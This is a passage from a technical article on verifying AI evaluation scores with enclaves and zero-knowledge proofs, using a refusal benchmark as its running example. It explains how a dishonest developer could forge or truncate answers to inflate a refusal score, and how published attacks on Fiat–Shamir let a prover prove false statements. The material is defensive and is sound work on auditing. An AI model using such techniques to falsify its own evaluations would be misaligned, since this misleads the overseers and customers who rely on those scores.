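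The results may also differ for innocent reasons. Two servers with the same GPUs and software could probably produce identical answers even if their CPUs came from different manufacturers. But different GPUs can round numbers differently, so the evaluator would have to accept scores that are close but not identical. If it allowed a difference of ten refusals, a developer that could forge one result could add as many as ten refusals to it without raising suspicion.

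The evaluator can reduce the risk to its prompts by rerunning only a random sample of them. Suppose the developer forged 40 of the 1,000 answers. A random sample of 100 has about a 99% chance of including at least one forgery, which the rerun will reveal if repeated runs give identical answers. The developer must commit to all its answers before it learns which prompts are in the sample.

This exposes only 100 prompts to the second enclave, but that enclave still needs all the weights, so the developer bears most of the added risk. The developer could avoid sending its weights to another site by producing a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't depend on trusted hardware.

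## How a zero-knowledge proof establishes a score

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover who knows a secret convinces a verifier that a statement about it is true. Here the developer is the prover, the customer is the verifier, and the weights are the secret. Soundness prevents the developer from convincing the customer of a false score, and zero knowledge keeps the weights hidden from the customer. The proof system also needs completeness, meaning that a developer with a true score can convince the customer.

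### The statement to prove

The customer knows the commitment c, the prompts x₁ to x₁₀₀₀, the model's program F, the settings s, the scoring rule R and the reported total. The developer proves that it knows weights M, a random number ρ and answers y₁ to y₁₀₀₀ for which

c = Commit(M; ρ)

yᵢ = F(M, xᵢ, s) for every i

zᵢ = R(xᵢ, yᵢ) for every i

z₁ + … + z₁₀₀₀ = 960

F also has to fix where each answer ends. Solberg points out that otherwise the opening of any valid answer would be valid too, so a server could cut answers short. This could easily distort a refusal test. A model might write "I can't help with that" and then explain how to build a weapon. If the developer stopped the answer after the first sentence, it would count as a refusal.

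Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a reply that was cut short as a valid shorter reply, whereas Sable's proof covers the stopping rule.

### Turning the model into integer arithmetic

These proof systems calculate with integers modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. Floating-point numbers fit this arithmetic badly, so the developer usually proves the computation of an integer version of the model. Solberg stores each weight as an integer from −127 to 127, with a power-of-two scale for each column of weights, and defines exactly how to round every intermediate result.

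Remainders can hide mistakes because different numbers can have the same remainder. If p were 101, for example, a developer could claim 49 where the model computes 150. Solberg uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. Each sum in the model's linear layers has at most 32,768 terms of at most 127 × 127 each, so it stays below 537 million and can't wrap around. Solberg works out a similar limit for every other step.

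If a value still falls outside its permitted range, the integer model has no defined output and an honest prover must abandon that prompt. The scoring rule should therefore specify how to count such prompts, as it does for blank answers.

The proved score belongs to the integer model, which can behave differently from the original. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, had the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at only 86.3% of positions in a sample of Wikipedia text. On tests of general knowledge and school maths, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. No such comparison exists for refusals, so a developer that proves 960 refusals for the integer model should either sell that version or measure how often the original refuses.

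Song instead proves answers produced by ordinary floating-point serving. In calibration runs on five models, it made no false rejections in about 3.8 million checks of intermediate results. These checks have to tolerate the rounding differences that occur in honest runs, and a low rate of false rejections doesn't show how much a dishonest developer could change within that tolerance.

### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

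Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose a layer multiplies its inputs A by the weights W to get C (a semicolon starts a new row):

A = [1 2; 3 4]

W = [3 5; 2 7]

C = [7 19; 17 43]

The prover represents each matrix as a polynomial. Row and column numbers start at 0, so A(0, 1) is the 2 in the first row.

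A(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k

W(k, j) = 3 + 2j − k + 3jk

C(i, j) = 7 + 10i + 12j + 14ij

W holds the same four weights as the earlier commitment example. By the rule for multiplying matrices,

C(i, j) = A(i, 0) × W(0, j) + A(i, 1) × W(1, j)

This equation holds for every i and j, including numbers that aren't real row or column positions. The verifier can therefore test it at a random point:

1. The verifier picks i = 2 and j = 3. The claimed product gives C(2, 3) = 147.
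2. The prover sends g(k) = A(2, k) × W(k, 3), which works out as 45 + 49k + 8k².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 45 + 102 = 147.
4. The verifier picks a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 369.
5. The verifier checks that A(2, 4) × W(4, 3) = 9 × 41 = 369.

Suppose the developer had claimed 44 instead of 43 for the last entry of C. Then C(2, 3) would be 153, and the true g would fail step 3. The developer could instead send a false polynomial such as 48 + 49k + 8k², which passes step 3 because 48 + 105 = 153. But at k = 4 it gives 372, so step 5 fails. Two different quadratics agree at at most two points, so a false one almost never passes step 5 when k is chosen at random from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities.

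A larger matrix needs more rounds because each round replaces one binary digit of the position k with a random number. In a layer 5,120 numbers wide, k has 13 binary digits, so there are 13 rounds, and the chance of fooling the verifier in them is at most 26 in 2¹²⁴. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications, while the prover's extra work for sumcheck grows with n².

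Step 5 requires two values that the verifier doesn't have, W(4, 3) and A(2, 4). The verifier can get W(4, 3) by asking the prover to open the weight commitment at that point. A(2, 4) depends on the output of the previous layer, so the prover runs another check on that layer, and so on back to the prompt. Solberg runs the prompt and the finished answer through the model in a single pass, then checks at each position that the next token is correct.

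Plain sumcheck is not zero knowledge, because g and the opened values reveal something about the weights. A proof for a closed model has to mask these values with random numbers. The masking may add little work. Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a tool called VEIL that adds zero knowledge to proof systems of this kind and slows the prover by about 3%.

### Checking non-linear steps with tables

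Some steps in a model, such as exponentials, are awkward to write as additions and multiplications. The proof system lists their allowed inputs and outputs in a public table, and the prover shows that the input and output of each such step match a row.

ReLU, a function used in many neural networks, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. A small table of its inputs and outputs has the rows (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The verifier picks a random multiplier, say 10, and turns each row into a single number by adding 10 times the output to the input. The rows become −1, 0, 11 and 22.

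If the layer applied ReLU to 1, 1 and −1, the prover's three lookups are 11, 11 and −1. A method called LogUp compares them with the table through fractions:

1/(Z − 11) + 1/(Z − 11) + 1/(Z + 1) = 2/(Z − 11) + 1/(Z + 1)

The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table row in use, multiplied by the number of times the layer used that row. A developer that claimed ReLU(−1) = 1 would add 1/(Z − 9) to the left side, but no table row produces that fraction on the right. The verifier tests the equation at a random Z.

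Solberg found that LogUp fails if a proof contains too many lookups. Modulo p, p copies of the false fraction add up to p/(Z − 9), which is 0, so the check doesn't detect them. A 16,384-token sequence in a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 700 billion lookups, far more than p. Sable therefore splits the lookups into chunks of at most about a billion.

The prover also has to show that the model chose the right tokens. At temperature 0, it proves that no token has a higher score than the chosen one. The running example uses temperature 0.7, so the choice depends on the seed. Suppose three tokens have sampling weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the seed gives a number from 0 to 9. Numbers 0 to 4 select the first token, 5 to 7 the second, and 8 and 9 the third. If the number is 6, the prover shows that it falls in the second token's range.

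### Opening the weight commitment

The sumcheck example ended with the claim that W(4, 3) = 41. The prover can compute this value by repeatedly folding the list of weights, 3, 5, 2, 7, to half its length. For j = 3, it combines each pair:

3 + 3 × (5 − 3) = 9

2 + 3 × (7 − 2) = 17

For k = 4, it combines the results:

9 + 4 × (17 − 9) = 41

The verifier needs evidence that the prover folded the committed weights. Sable's commitment stretches the list of weights to twice its length with a Reed–Solomon code, a form of error correction. Any two different sets of weights then differ in more than half of the positions in the stretched list. The prover stores the stretched list in a Merkle tree, folds it with random numbers and commits to each shorter list. The verifier opens random positions to check that each list follows from the one before. A sumcheck connects the final number to the value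 at the requested point.

These openings would eventually reveal a closed model's weights if the prover didn't mask them. FlashProve hides the weights, but its commitment supports only a limited number of proofs. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, which is more than enough for an evaluation with 1,000 prompts.

An evaluation uses the same weights for every prompt, so the prover can share some of the work across prompts. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method that proves facts about a weight matrix once and reuses that proof in later multiplications.

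### Replacing the verifier's random numbers with hashes

So far the verifier has chosen i, j, k and Z while the prover waited. The customer could act as the verifier, but a record of the exchange wouldn't convince anyone else, since the customer might have told the developer the numbers in advance.

The Fiat–Shamir transformation, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986, removes the conversation. The prover computes each random number by hashing the statement and all the messages so far. In the sumcheck example, k would be

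k = H(statement ‖ earlier messages ‖ g)

Changing g also changes k, so the developer can't choose a false polynomial to suit a known k. The developer sends the customer one finished file, and anyone can later recompute the hashes and check the file.

The developer can still try many false messages in private, hoping that one produces a favorable hash. If each attempt succeeds with probability ε, the chance that at least one of Q attempts succeeds is at most Qε. Solberg puts ε at 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, so even with 2⁶⁰ attempts, a cheating developer would have less than one chance in eight trillion of succeeding. This calculation treats the hash function as a source of perfectly random numbers, an assumption that cryptographers call the random oracle model.

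### The first full proposal for evaluation proofs

South and colleagues combined proofs of single model runs into what they call a verifiable evaluation attestation. Their software, ezkl, reads a model in ONNX, a standard file format, and converts its operations into equations. It then creates a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else. For each test input, the developer runs the model normally and produces a proof that contains the output and a hash of the weights.

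They offer three ways to package the proofs:

- The developer publishes them all in one bundle, and anyone can compute the score. Readers can also look for problems that the developer didn't report, such as worse results for one group of people. But the bundle exposes every answer, and a competitor could train a copycat model on them.
- A further proof confirms that all the single proofs are valid and combines their outputs. This is useful on a blockchain, but it costs more and still exposes the answers.
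- A custom proof checks the single proofs, computes the score and reveals only that. Somebody then has to audit the code that computes it.

The third option suits the running example because the 40 prompts that the model didn't refuse may have produced dangerous answers. With any of the three options, the customer has to confirm that the package covers each of the 1,000 prompts exactly once and that every proof has the same weight hash.

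The demonstrations covered simple statistical models, image networks and small language models. These are some of the measured costs for one run:

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 276 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of sequence model | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 4.1 GB |
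| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s | 16 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s | 219 GB |

Proving time depends more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters, which is why nanoGPT took almost 20 times as long as the larger image generator. Memory for the proving key was the main limit on model size.

For a language model, each of these proofs covers only one token. At the proving speed for nanoGPT, proving one token for each of 1,000 prompts would take 32 days if the proofs ran one after another. They can run in parallel, because the developer generates all the answers before proving them. Newer provers are much faster and handle far larger models.

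South and colleagues also proposed a way to check answers after the evaluation. A customer that receives answer y* to prompt x* can challenge the developer to prove that the weights with the published hash give y* for x*. If customers challenge at random, a developer that often uses another model is likely to get caught. The group suggested rewarding customers who find a mismatch, because each proof is expensive.

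A successful response proves that the developer has weights that can produce the answer, which is slightly weaker than proving that it used them at the time. Random sampling weakens the check further, because many different answers are possible at a temperature such as 0.7. The challenge should therefore also fix the seed. Otherwise the developer could search for a seed that makes the evaluated model give the answer that another model wrote.

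### Proving how the answers were scored

An exact-match score is cheap to prove. Suppose the test has multiple-choice questions, and d is the difference between the model's answer and the correct one, both written as numbers. The prover supplies an extra number v and shows that

z = 1 − d × v

z × d = 0

If the answer is correct, d is 0 and the first equation makes z equal 1. If it is wrong, the second equation makes z equal 0. These two multiplications per question are negligible next to the billions needed to run the model.

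Benchmarks that run the model's output take more work to prove. HumanEval, for example, asks a model to write programs and then tests them. South and colleagues say that it would be easy to publish proofs of every token and let others run the programs. To keep the programs secret, the developer would also have to prove that the tokens are in the right order and that each program ran correctly.

Deciding whether an answer is a refusal usually takes judgement, so the running example uses a second language model as the grader. A program that searched for phrases such as "I can't help" would miss some refusals and count some harmful answers that begin politely as refusals. Because the answers are secret, the proof has to include the grading. If the developer published them, anyone could run the open-weight grader on them.

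The statement then needs a commitment to the grader's weights, g, and its instructions, t:

g = Commit(G; ρ′)

zᵢ = 1 if F_G(G, t, xᵢ, yᵢ) = "refusal", and 0 otherwise

The developer can prove the answers and the grades separately, as long as both proofs contain the same Merkle root for the answers. This root links the two proofs in the same way that the shared hash links two enclaves.

The grader has to read every answer, so a grader as large as the tested model could roughly double the computation. If the two models split text into different tokens, the proof also has to show that the grader's input spells out the same text as the tested model's answer. A small grader with the same tokenizer would avoid most of this extra work but might make more mistakes. Like an attestation, the proof can't cover grades that people give.

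### Public and hidden test data

If the prompts are public, the verifier includes them in the statement. If the test is hidden, the statement contains only the salted Merkle root, and the developer also proves that the prompts it used belong to the tree with that root.

A score on an unknown test means little by itself. South and colleagues suggest two uses for such a score. A developer could show that its new model scores higher than its old one on the same hidden test, or a company or regulator could maintain a private benchmark and publish its hash. The test's owner could also separately prove facts about the test, such as how many prompts concern cyberattacks.

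A zero-knowledge proof hides the test prompts from the customer but not from the developer, which needs them to run the model. If the developer commits to the weights before seeing the prompts, it can't tune that model to the test. It could still train its next model on those prompts, so the evaluator needs new ones for that model. An enclave can hide the prompts from both the customer and the developer. South and colleagues mention an earlier scheme for image models that combined proofs with homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it.

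### What soundness depends on

A customer who checks a proof doesn't have to trust Intel or NVIDIA but still relies on cryptographic assumptions. The security of hash-based systems such as Sable depends on nobody being able to find two different inputs with the same hash. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) says the two companies have restricted access to their findings about cryptographic weaknesses.

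Some proof systems also need a trusted setup. The system that South and colleagues used relies on public parameters generated from secret random numbers, and anyone who knew all those secrets could forge proofs. Many people each contributed a secret, and the parameters remain safe if at least one person destroyed theirs. Hash-based systems can avoid this step.

The customer also has to get the statement from a reliable source. Solberg warns that a server must never supply the hash of the lookup tables, because a server that chooses the tables can change what the model computes. Sable's soundness assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Customers can't check this for a closed model, so the developer would have to prove it once for each release.

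#### The attack on Fiat–Shamir

In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed how to prove false statements with a system based on GKR, a protocol built from repeated sumchecks. Sable uses a form of GKR for its table lookups. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains that the attack works with any hash function.

The system first hashes the program being proved, then uses further hashes to decide which parts of the calculation to check. The attackers wrote a program that contains the same hash function. When they give the program its own hash as a secret input, it can compute which parts will be checked and arrange its calculation to pass. They could hide this code inside a useful program without changing its normal results. For example, a score calculator could give correct scores whenever anyone tested it and still let its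 author prove a false one.

Polyhedra, a company that sells a version of the system, quickly released a fix the three researchers had suggested. Eylon Yogev and Gal Arnon later found another. Both fixes require the program to be simpler than the hash function, so that it can't compute the hash itself. This requirement may be too strict for an evaluation with hidden prompts, because the proof has to compute hashes to check the prompts' Merkle tree.

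*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to systems that first run a program to generate the equations they will prove. The extended attack affects variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora. Fenzi also proved that a simple change stops this attack. The prover computes the first random number from the finished equations instead of from the program that generated them.

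Experts disagree about how dangerous the 2025 attack on Fiat–Shamir is in practice. Ran Canetti told Quanta Magazine that it was "probably a pretty serious attack", because an attacker could slip malicious code into a complicated program. Justin Thaler thought people were unlikely to choose such programs. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* (2025) calls the situations the attack covers "still highly contrived", but adds that the attack makes general security proofs for Fiat–Shamir impossible.

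For an evaluation, the risk depends largely on who writes the program. A developer can't easily hide this attack in a public transformer program with a short scoring rule. Hiding it would be much easier in a secret architecture or thousands of lines of evaluation code that the developer supplied. The customer should therefore insist that an independent auditor read the program, as it would for an enclave. If only the customer needs to be convinced, it can also avoid Fiat–Shamir by choosing the random numbers itself.

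#### Bugs and machine-checked protocols

In the near term, Thaler worries more about bugs in the software. An audit found that one verifier calculated its final random number without including some of the messages the number was supposed to test. A dishonest prover could use this to forge a proof of a false statement. The bug has since been fixed, but any proof that the faulty verifier accepted would need checking again.

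Developers have started using Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to find such mistakes. The FlashProve team proved in Lean that its protocol is complete, sound and zero knowledge. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the release includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a faster one in C++. The two agreed on every test proof. The team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so people still have to compare them.

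Nobody has formally verified FlashProve's prover. A bug in it could harm the developer, because a prover that fails to mask its messages properly might leak the weights. Such a bug can't make a correct verifier accept a false score, so it doesn't threaten the customer.

*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) addresses the gap between mathematics and code by translating production cryptographic software into Lean and using AI to prove that it meets its specification.

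A machine-checked proof covers only the claims and assumptions it states. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) assumes that a verifier picks random numbers, and makes no security claim for the version that uses Fiat–Shamir. The proof checker can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a very short false proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, so anyone relying on a protocol checked with one of those versions should recheck it with a corrected one.

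## What it costs to prove evaluations of large models

In 2024, South and colleagues needed 46 minutes to prove the computation for one token from a language model with 250,000 parameters. By November 2026, one graphics card could prove the computation for a 4,096-token sequence from a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds.

### From single passes to whole answers

zkLLM, also published in 2024, was much faster than general-purpose tools because it used protocols designed for the operations in language models. It took 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. The developer also had to spend 986 seconds committing to the weights, but only once per model.

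*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proved a run of GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million parameters, in under 25 seconds using only a CPU. This was about 185 times faster than an earlier general tool.

Neither zkGPT nor zkLLM proved a whole answer. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and says zkLLM covers only some parts of the process. The DeepProve system covers every token the model writes. It proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3, or up to 1,855 a minute when several machines share the work.

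These models are tiny by current standards. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains why larger ones are hard to prove. AI chips are built for low-precision arithmetic, while proofs use exact arithmetic on larger numbers. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value, and these can take up far more memory than the weights. In one system for proving training, a single step of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and fitted on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

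### Sable: 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds

Sable also works layer by layer, and recomputes intermediate values instead of storing them all. Solberg tested it on an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 with 96 gigabytes of memory. Proving one 4,096-token sequence with Qwen2.5-32B cost 6.4 cents at a public rental price of $2.50 an hour. Proving four such sequences together took 253 seconds and cost less per sequence, 4.4 cents, because they shared the work on the weights.

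Sable generates proofs 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token. Some of the speedup comes from a newer GPU, and some may come from proving less, since Sable doesn't hide the weights. Solberg's formula implies that 1,000 proofs for the running example would expose about 3.6% of the encoded weights.

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens through Solberg's own engine, and about 90 times as long as running them through a standard 8-bit serving program. Both comparisons use long prompts followed by only 16 generated tokens. This raises the ratios, because models process prompts much faster than they generate text, while proving takes about the same time for either. With 32 requests at once, Solberg's engine generated 428 tokens a second. At that speed, generating 4,096 tokens takes the equivalent of 9.6 seconds, so proving a long answer would take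 only about ten times as long as generating it.

The integer arithmetic costs some accuracy:

| Qwen2.5-32B version | General knowledge (MMLU) | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary 8-bit | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Sable's integer version | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The integer version's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was also 8.3% higher than the original's, compared with 0.7% for ordinary 8-bit weights and activations. Solberg traced about a third of this gap to one step in the attention calculation. Making that step more precise would increase proving time by an estimated 30% to 68%.

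A model's style can change even when its accuracy changes little. On the maths test, the newer Qwen3-32B sometimes began by thinking aloud ("Okay, let's see..."). The original did this in 92 of 1,319 answers and the integer version in 527, though its accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. Solberg ran this test without a chat template, so the difference might be smaller in normal use. Still, a change in how answers begin could greatly affect refusals.

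### FlashProve: a larger model and a shorter window

FlashProve hides the weights and handles a much larger model, Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning it has many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token, so each token involves about 16 billion parameters. Anthropic says such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development.

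According to Solberg, FlashProve processes 24 windows of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds on one H100, or about 111 input tokens a second. By default, each proof checks only one output token, the most likely continuation of its window.

If the 1,000 answers in the running example averaged 300 tokens, proving every token under FlashProve's default policy would take 300,000 proofs, or about 32 days on one H100. An optional policy checks every token of a stored answer in one proof, which would cut the time to about 2.6 hours if each prompt and its answer fit in one window. However, this policy's test is looser than checking that the model chose the most likely token. FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, so it couldn't prove that the developer used the example's temperature of 0.7 and the agreed seed.

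FlashProve converts another party's 4-bit version of Maverick to integer arithmetic. On two sets of text, the converted model's most likely token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. Anthropic's team didn't run a benchmark to measure the effect on the model's abilities.

Pogorelec reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. This is close to Sable's overhead of about 90 times relative to 8-bit serving, so hiding the weights doesn't seem to increase the overhead of proofs drastically.

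### Proving a loss instead of an answer

An evaluator can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring how likely the model is to produce a given text, without asking it to write anything. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove a model's loss on text that an auditor chooses. For a text of n tokens,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th token after reading the ones before it. If an auditor writes a three-token refusal and the model gives its tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is 1.02. A lower loss means the model was more likely to write that refusal.

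The auditor first decides what to measure and which values are acceptable. The developer then fixes the model's program and commits to the weights. The auditor reveals the texts only after that.

The auditor could pair harmful prompts with refusals and check that the loss is low. This wouldn't replace the score of 960, because a model can refuse in words the auditor didn't choose, or give a refusal a high probability and still comply in some runs. The method suits questions about probabilities better, such as whether a model has memorised a particular document.

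Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, all at a length of 512 tokens. These times come from benchmarks of individual operators, such as matrix multiplication, and exclude operators they didn't test, so a complete proof would take longer.

### Proving a random sample of answers

A developer can also save money by proving only some of the 1,000 answers. As when rerunning a sample on a second enclave, it first commits to all of them, and the verifier then picks n at random. If the developer forged f answers out of N, the chance of catching at least one is

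1 − C(N − f, n)/C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For small samples, this is close to 1 − (1 − f/N)ⁿ. At Sable's price for 4,096-token answers, the chances and costs are:

| Answers proved | Chance of catching 40 forgeries | Chance of catching 5 forgeries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 5% | $0.64 |
| 50 | 88% | 23% | $3.20 |
| 100 | 99% | 41% | $6.40 |
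| 200 | Over 99.9% | 67% | $12.80 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | $64 |

Sampling is likely to catch a developer that reports 960 refusals when the model gave only 920, but less likely to catch one that forges just the five it needs to reach a threshold. If all 100 sampled answers pass the check, the verifier can be about 95% confident that the developer forged no more than 28, so the true score could still be as low as 0.932.

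If the sample came from a hash instead of from the verifier, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, the developer could keep changing a random salt until the sample missed every forgery. With 40 forgeries and a sample of 100, this would take about 74 attempts on average. To keep the developer's chance of success below one in a trillion after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the sample would have to include about 820 of the 1,000 answers, which removes most of the saving.

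### Checking random parts of each computation

FlashProve-Next applies the same idea within each answer. The developer serves the model normally, records its intermediate results and commits to them. It then proves randomly chosen blocks of the calculation. If a fraction σ of the computation is wrong, k random checks catch it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If half the computation is wrong, ten checks miss it about once in 1,000 times. That would be enough if the developer had only one attempt, but Song lets a hash choose which blocks to check so that anyone can verify the proof, and a developer could retry until the hash picks blocks without errors. To allow for 2⁶⁴ attempts, the design uses 105 checks in each of three groups. Catching errors in a tenth of the computation, rather than half, would take 691 checks per group and make proving about 6.6 times as much work.

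Song acknowledges that, at the default setting, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still be accepted. This may be tolerable for detecting a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, the kind of cheating Song addresses, but it would be a serious weakness in a refusal test. A developer could replace the first few tokens of each answer with "I can't help with that" and let the model continue from there. Those tokens could decide the grade while being far too few to cause a rejection.

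FlashProve-Next is also still slow. It took 450 seconds to prove a response from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using 153 checks and an external seed. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model took only 1.49 seconds, but it proved a narrower statement and didn't hide the weights it checked.

Another group gives up the zero-knowledge proof altogether. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the developer put every intermediate value in a Merkle tree. The verifier then follows a random path back from the answer to the prompt:

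1. Pick one value in the output.
2. Open that value, the values that feed into it and the weights that connect them.
3. Recompute the value and compare the two.
4. Pick one of the values that fed into it and repeat, until the path reaches the prompt.

The group first tried checking single values at random. This often missed a substituted model because the differences appeared mainly in the later layers. Checking values along a path worked better. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, it detected models that behaved very differently from the agreed one. It also caught several attempts to forge the intermediate values, including one that swapped the scores of possible outputs. The developer needs only milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof.

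The security argument depends on these experiments and covers only models whose behavior differs substantially from the agreed model's, so a slightly altered version might pass. Opening the values also reveals some of the weights. The method would suit repeated spot checks of an open model better than proving one important score for a closed model.

A verifier could also check only some layers. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer separately and ranks the layers by how much small changes to them affect the output. For GPT-2, checking the top half covered 65% of this sensitivity, compared with 54% for a random half. But a developer that knows which layers the verifier will skip can put false results there, so *NanoZK* still requires checking every layer for a full guarantee.

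### The systems compared

In this table, a dash marks a missing figure. Only Sable and DeepProve prove whole answers in full.

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | Weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | Under 200 kB | – | Yes |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | About 32 | CPU | 21.8 s | – | – | Yes |
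| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | Whole answer | CPU | 0.7 s per token | – | 1–3.7 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 19 s | No |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 40 s | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 18.8 MB per request | – | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT, tested operators only | 13 billion | 512 | A100 | 131 s | – | Under 0.5 s | Yes |
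| FlashProve-Next, random checks | Qwen3-0.6B | – | RTX 6000D | 450 s | 8 MiB | – | Yes |

The startup Attestable has also published a result for a large model. Xia and colleagues list its system as proving 53 tokens a second from Gemma 4 31B on one H100, a little faster than Sable's 44 on a different GPU. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, Attestable calls its figures alpha results and currently limits each window to 16,000 tokens.

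### Two budgets

Using Sable to prove all 1,000 answers in the running example would cost the developer about $64 and take 26 hours on one GPU, or 2.6 hours on ten, if each prompt and answer together came to 4,096 tokens. The proof files would total about 132 gibibytes, and checking them would take a little over five hours on one processor core. Proving the grading as well could double the cost. Most refusals are much shorter than 4,096 tokens, so the actual cost would probably be lower.

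Evaluations of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, can involve far more text. At the same price per token, proving one billion tokens would cost about $16,000 and take 261 days of GPU time. A developer with 100 GPUs could finish in under three days. The proofs would take up about 31 tebibytes.

This second estimate is too low for long runs. Each token in a run depends on everything before it, so the developer can't cut a long run into independent 4,096-token pieces. The work for attention, the part of the model that compares each token with earlier ones, grows with the square of the run's length. At 16,384 tokens, attention is already about half of Sable's work, though the price for a billion tokens rises only to about $17,000. If that trend continued to runs of 131,072 tokens, a billion tokens would cost around $74,000. Sable can't yet produce such proofs, because it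 ran out of GPU memory at 32,000 tokens.

### Are these proofs still impractical?

In early 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues wrote in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that cryptographic proofs "remain infeasible for use for large models". Anchuri and colleagues, also writing in early 2026, put the usual overhead at 1,000 times or more and considered full proofs infeasible, giving zkLLM's 15 minutes as an example.

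The systems released that November have made these figures outdated, but both groups were mainly concerned with proving the answers of a live service, where the objection still holds. A service handling a million 4,096-token requests a day would pay $64,000 a day for Sable proofs, and customers would have to download 135 mebibytes with every answer. Solberg plans to compress each proof by proving that its verification succeeded, but has built only part of that system.

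An evaluation is different because the developer needs to run it only once for each release. Anchuri and colleagues make a similar exception for training, which happens rarely enough that slow proofs are acceptable. Even $74,000, let alone $64, is small compared with the cost of training a leading model. Paying engineers to adapt the proof system to the developer's own model would probably cost more.

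### What remains unmeasured for the largest closed models

All the models in the comparison have public weights, even where the proof system can hide weights. The largest closed models may have trillions of parameters, and their developers often keep the architecture secret too. FlashProve-Next is designed to hide the architecture, but Song leaves hiding the differences between architectures for later work.

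Proving time for large models is hard to predict from the existing results. For a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, proving about four million tokens would take 32 hours on one H100 at FlashProve's speed per active parameter. At Sable's speed on a smaller mixture of experts, it would take 15 days on the GPU Sable used, partly because Sable has to commit to all the weights, including those a token doesn't use.

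Memory may be a problem before speed is. FlashProve needed about 260 gigabytes of memory in the host computer, on top of the GPU's own memory. In tests by Xia and colleagues, a proof of fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter model failed on a GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory but finished on one with 80.

No system in the table has proved a long, randomly sampled answer from a model of Maverick's size while hiding the model's weights. Sable proves whole answers, including the random sampling, and FlashProve handles a model of that size and hides its weights. A developer of a closed model would need one prover that does all of this.

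## Linking the evaluated weights to the model users are served

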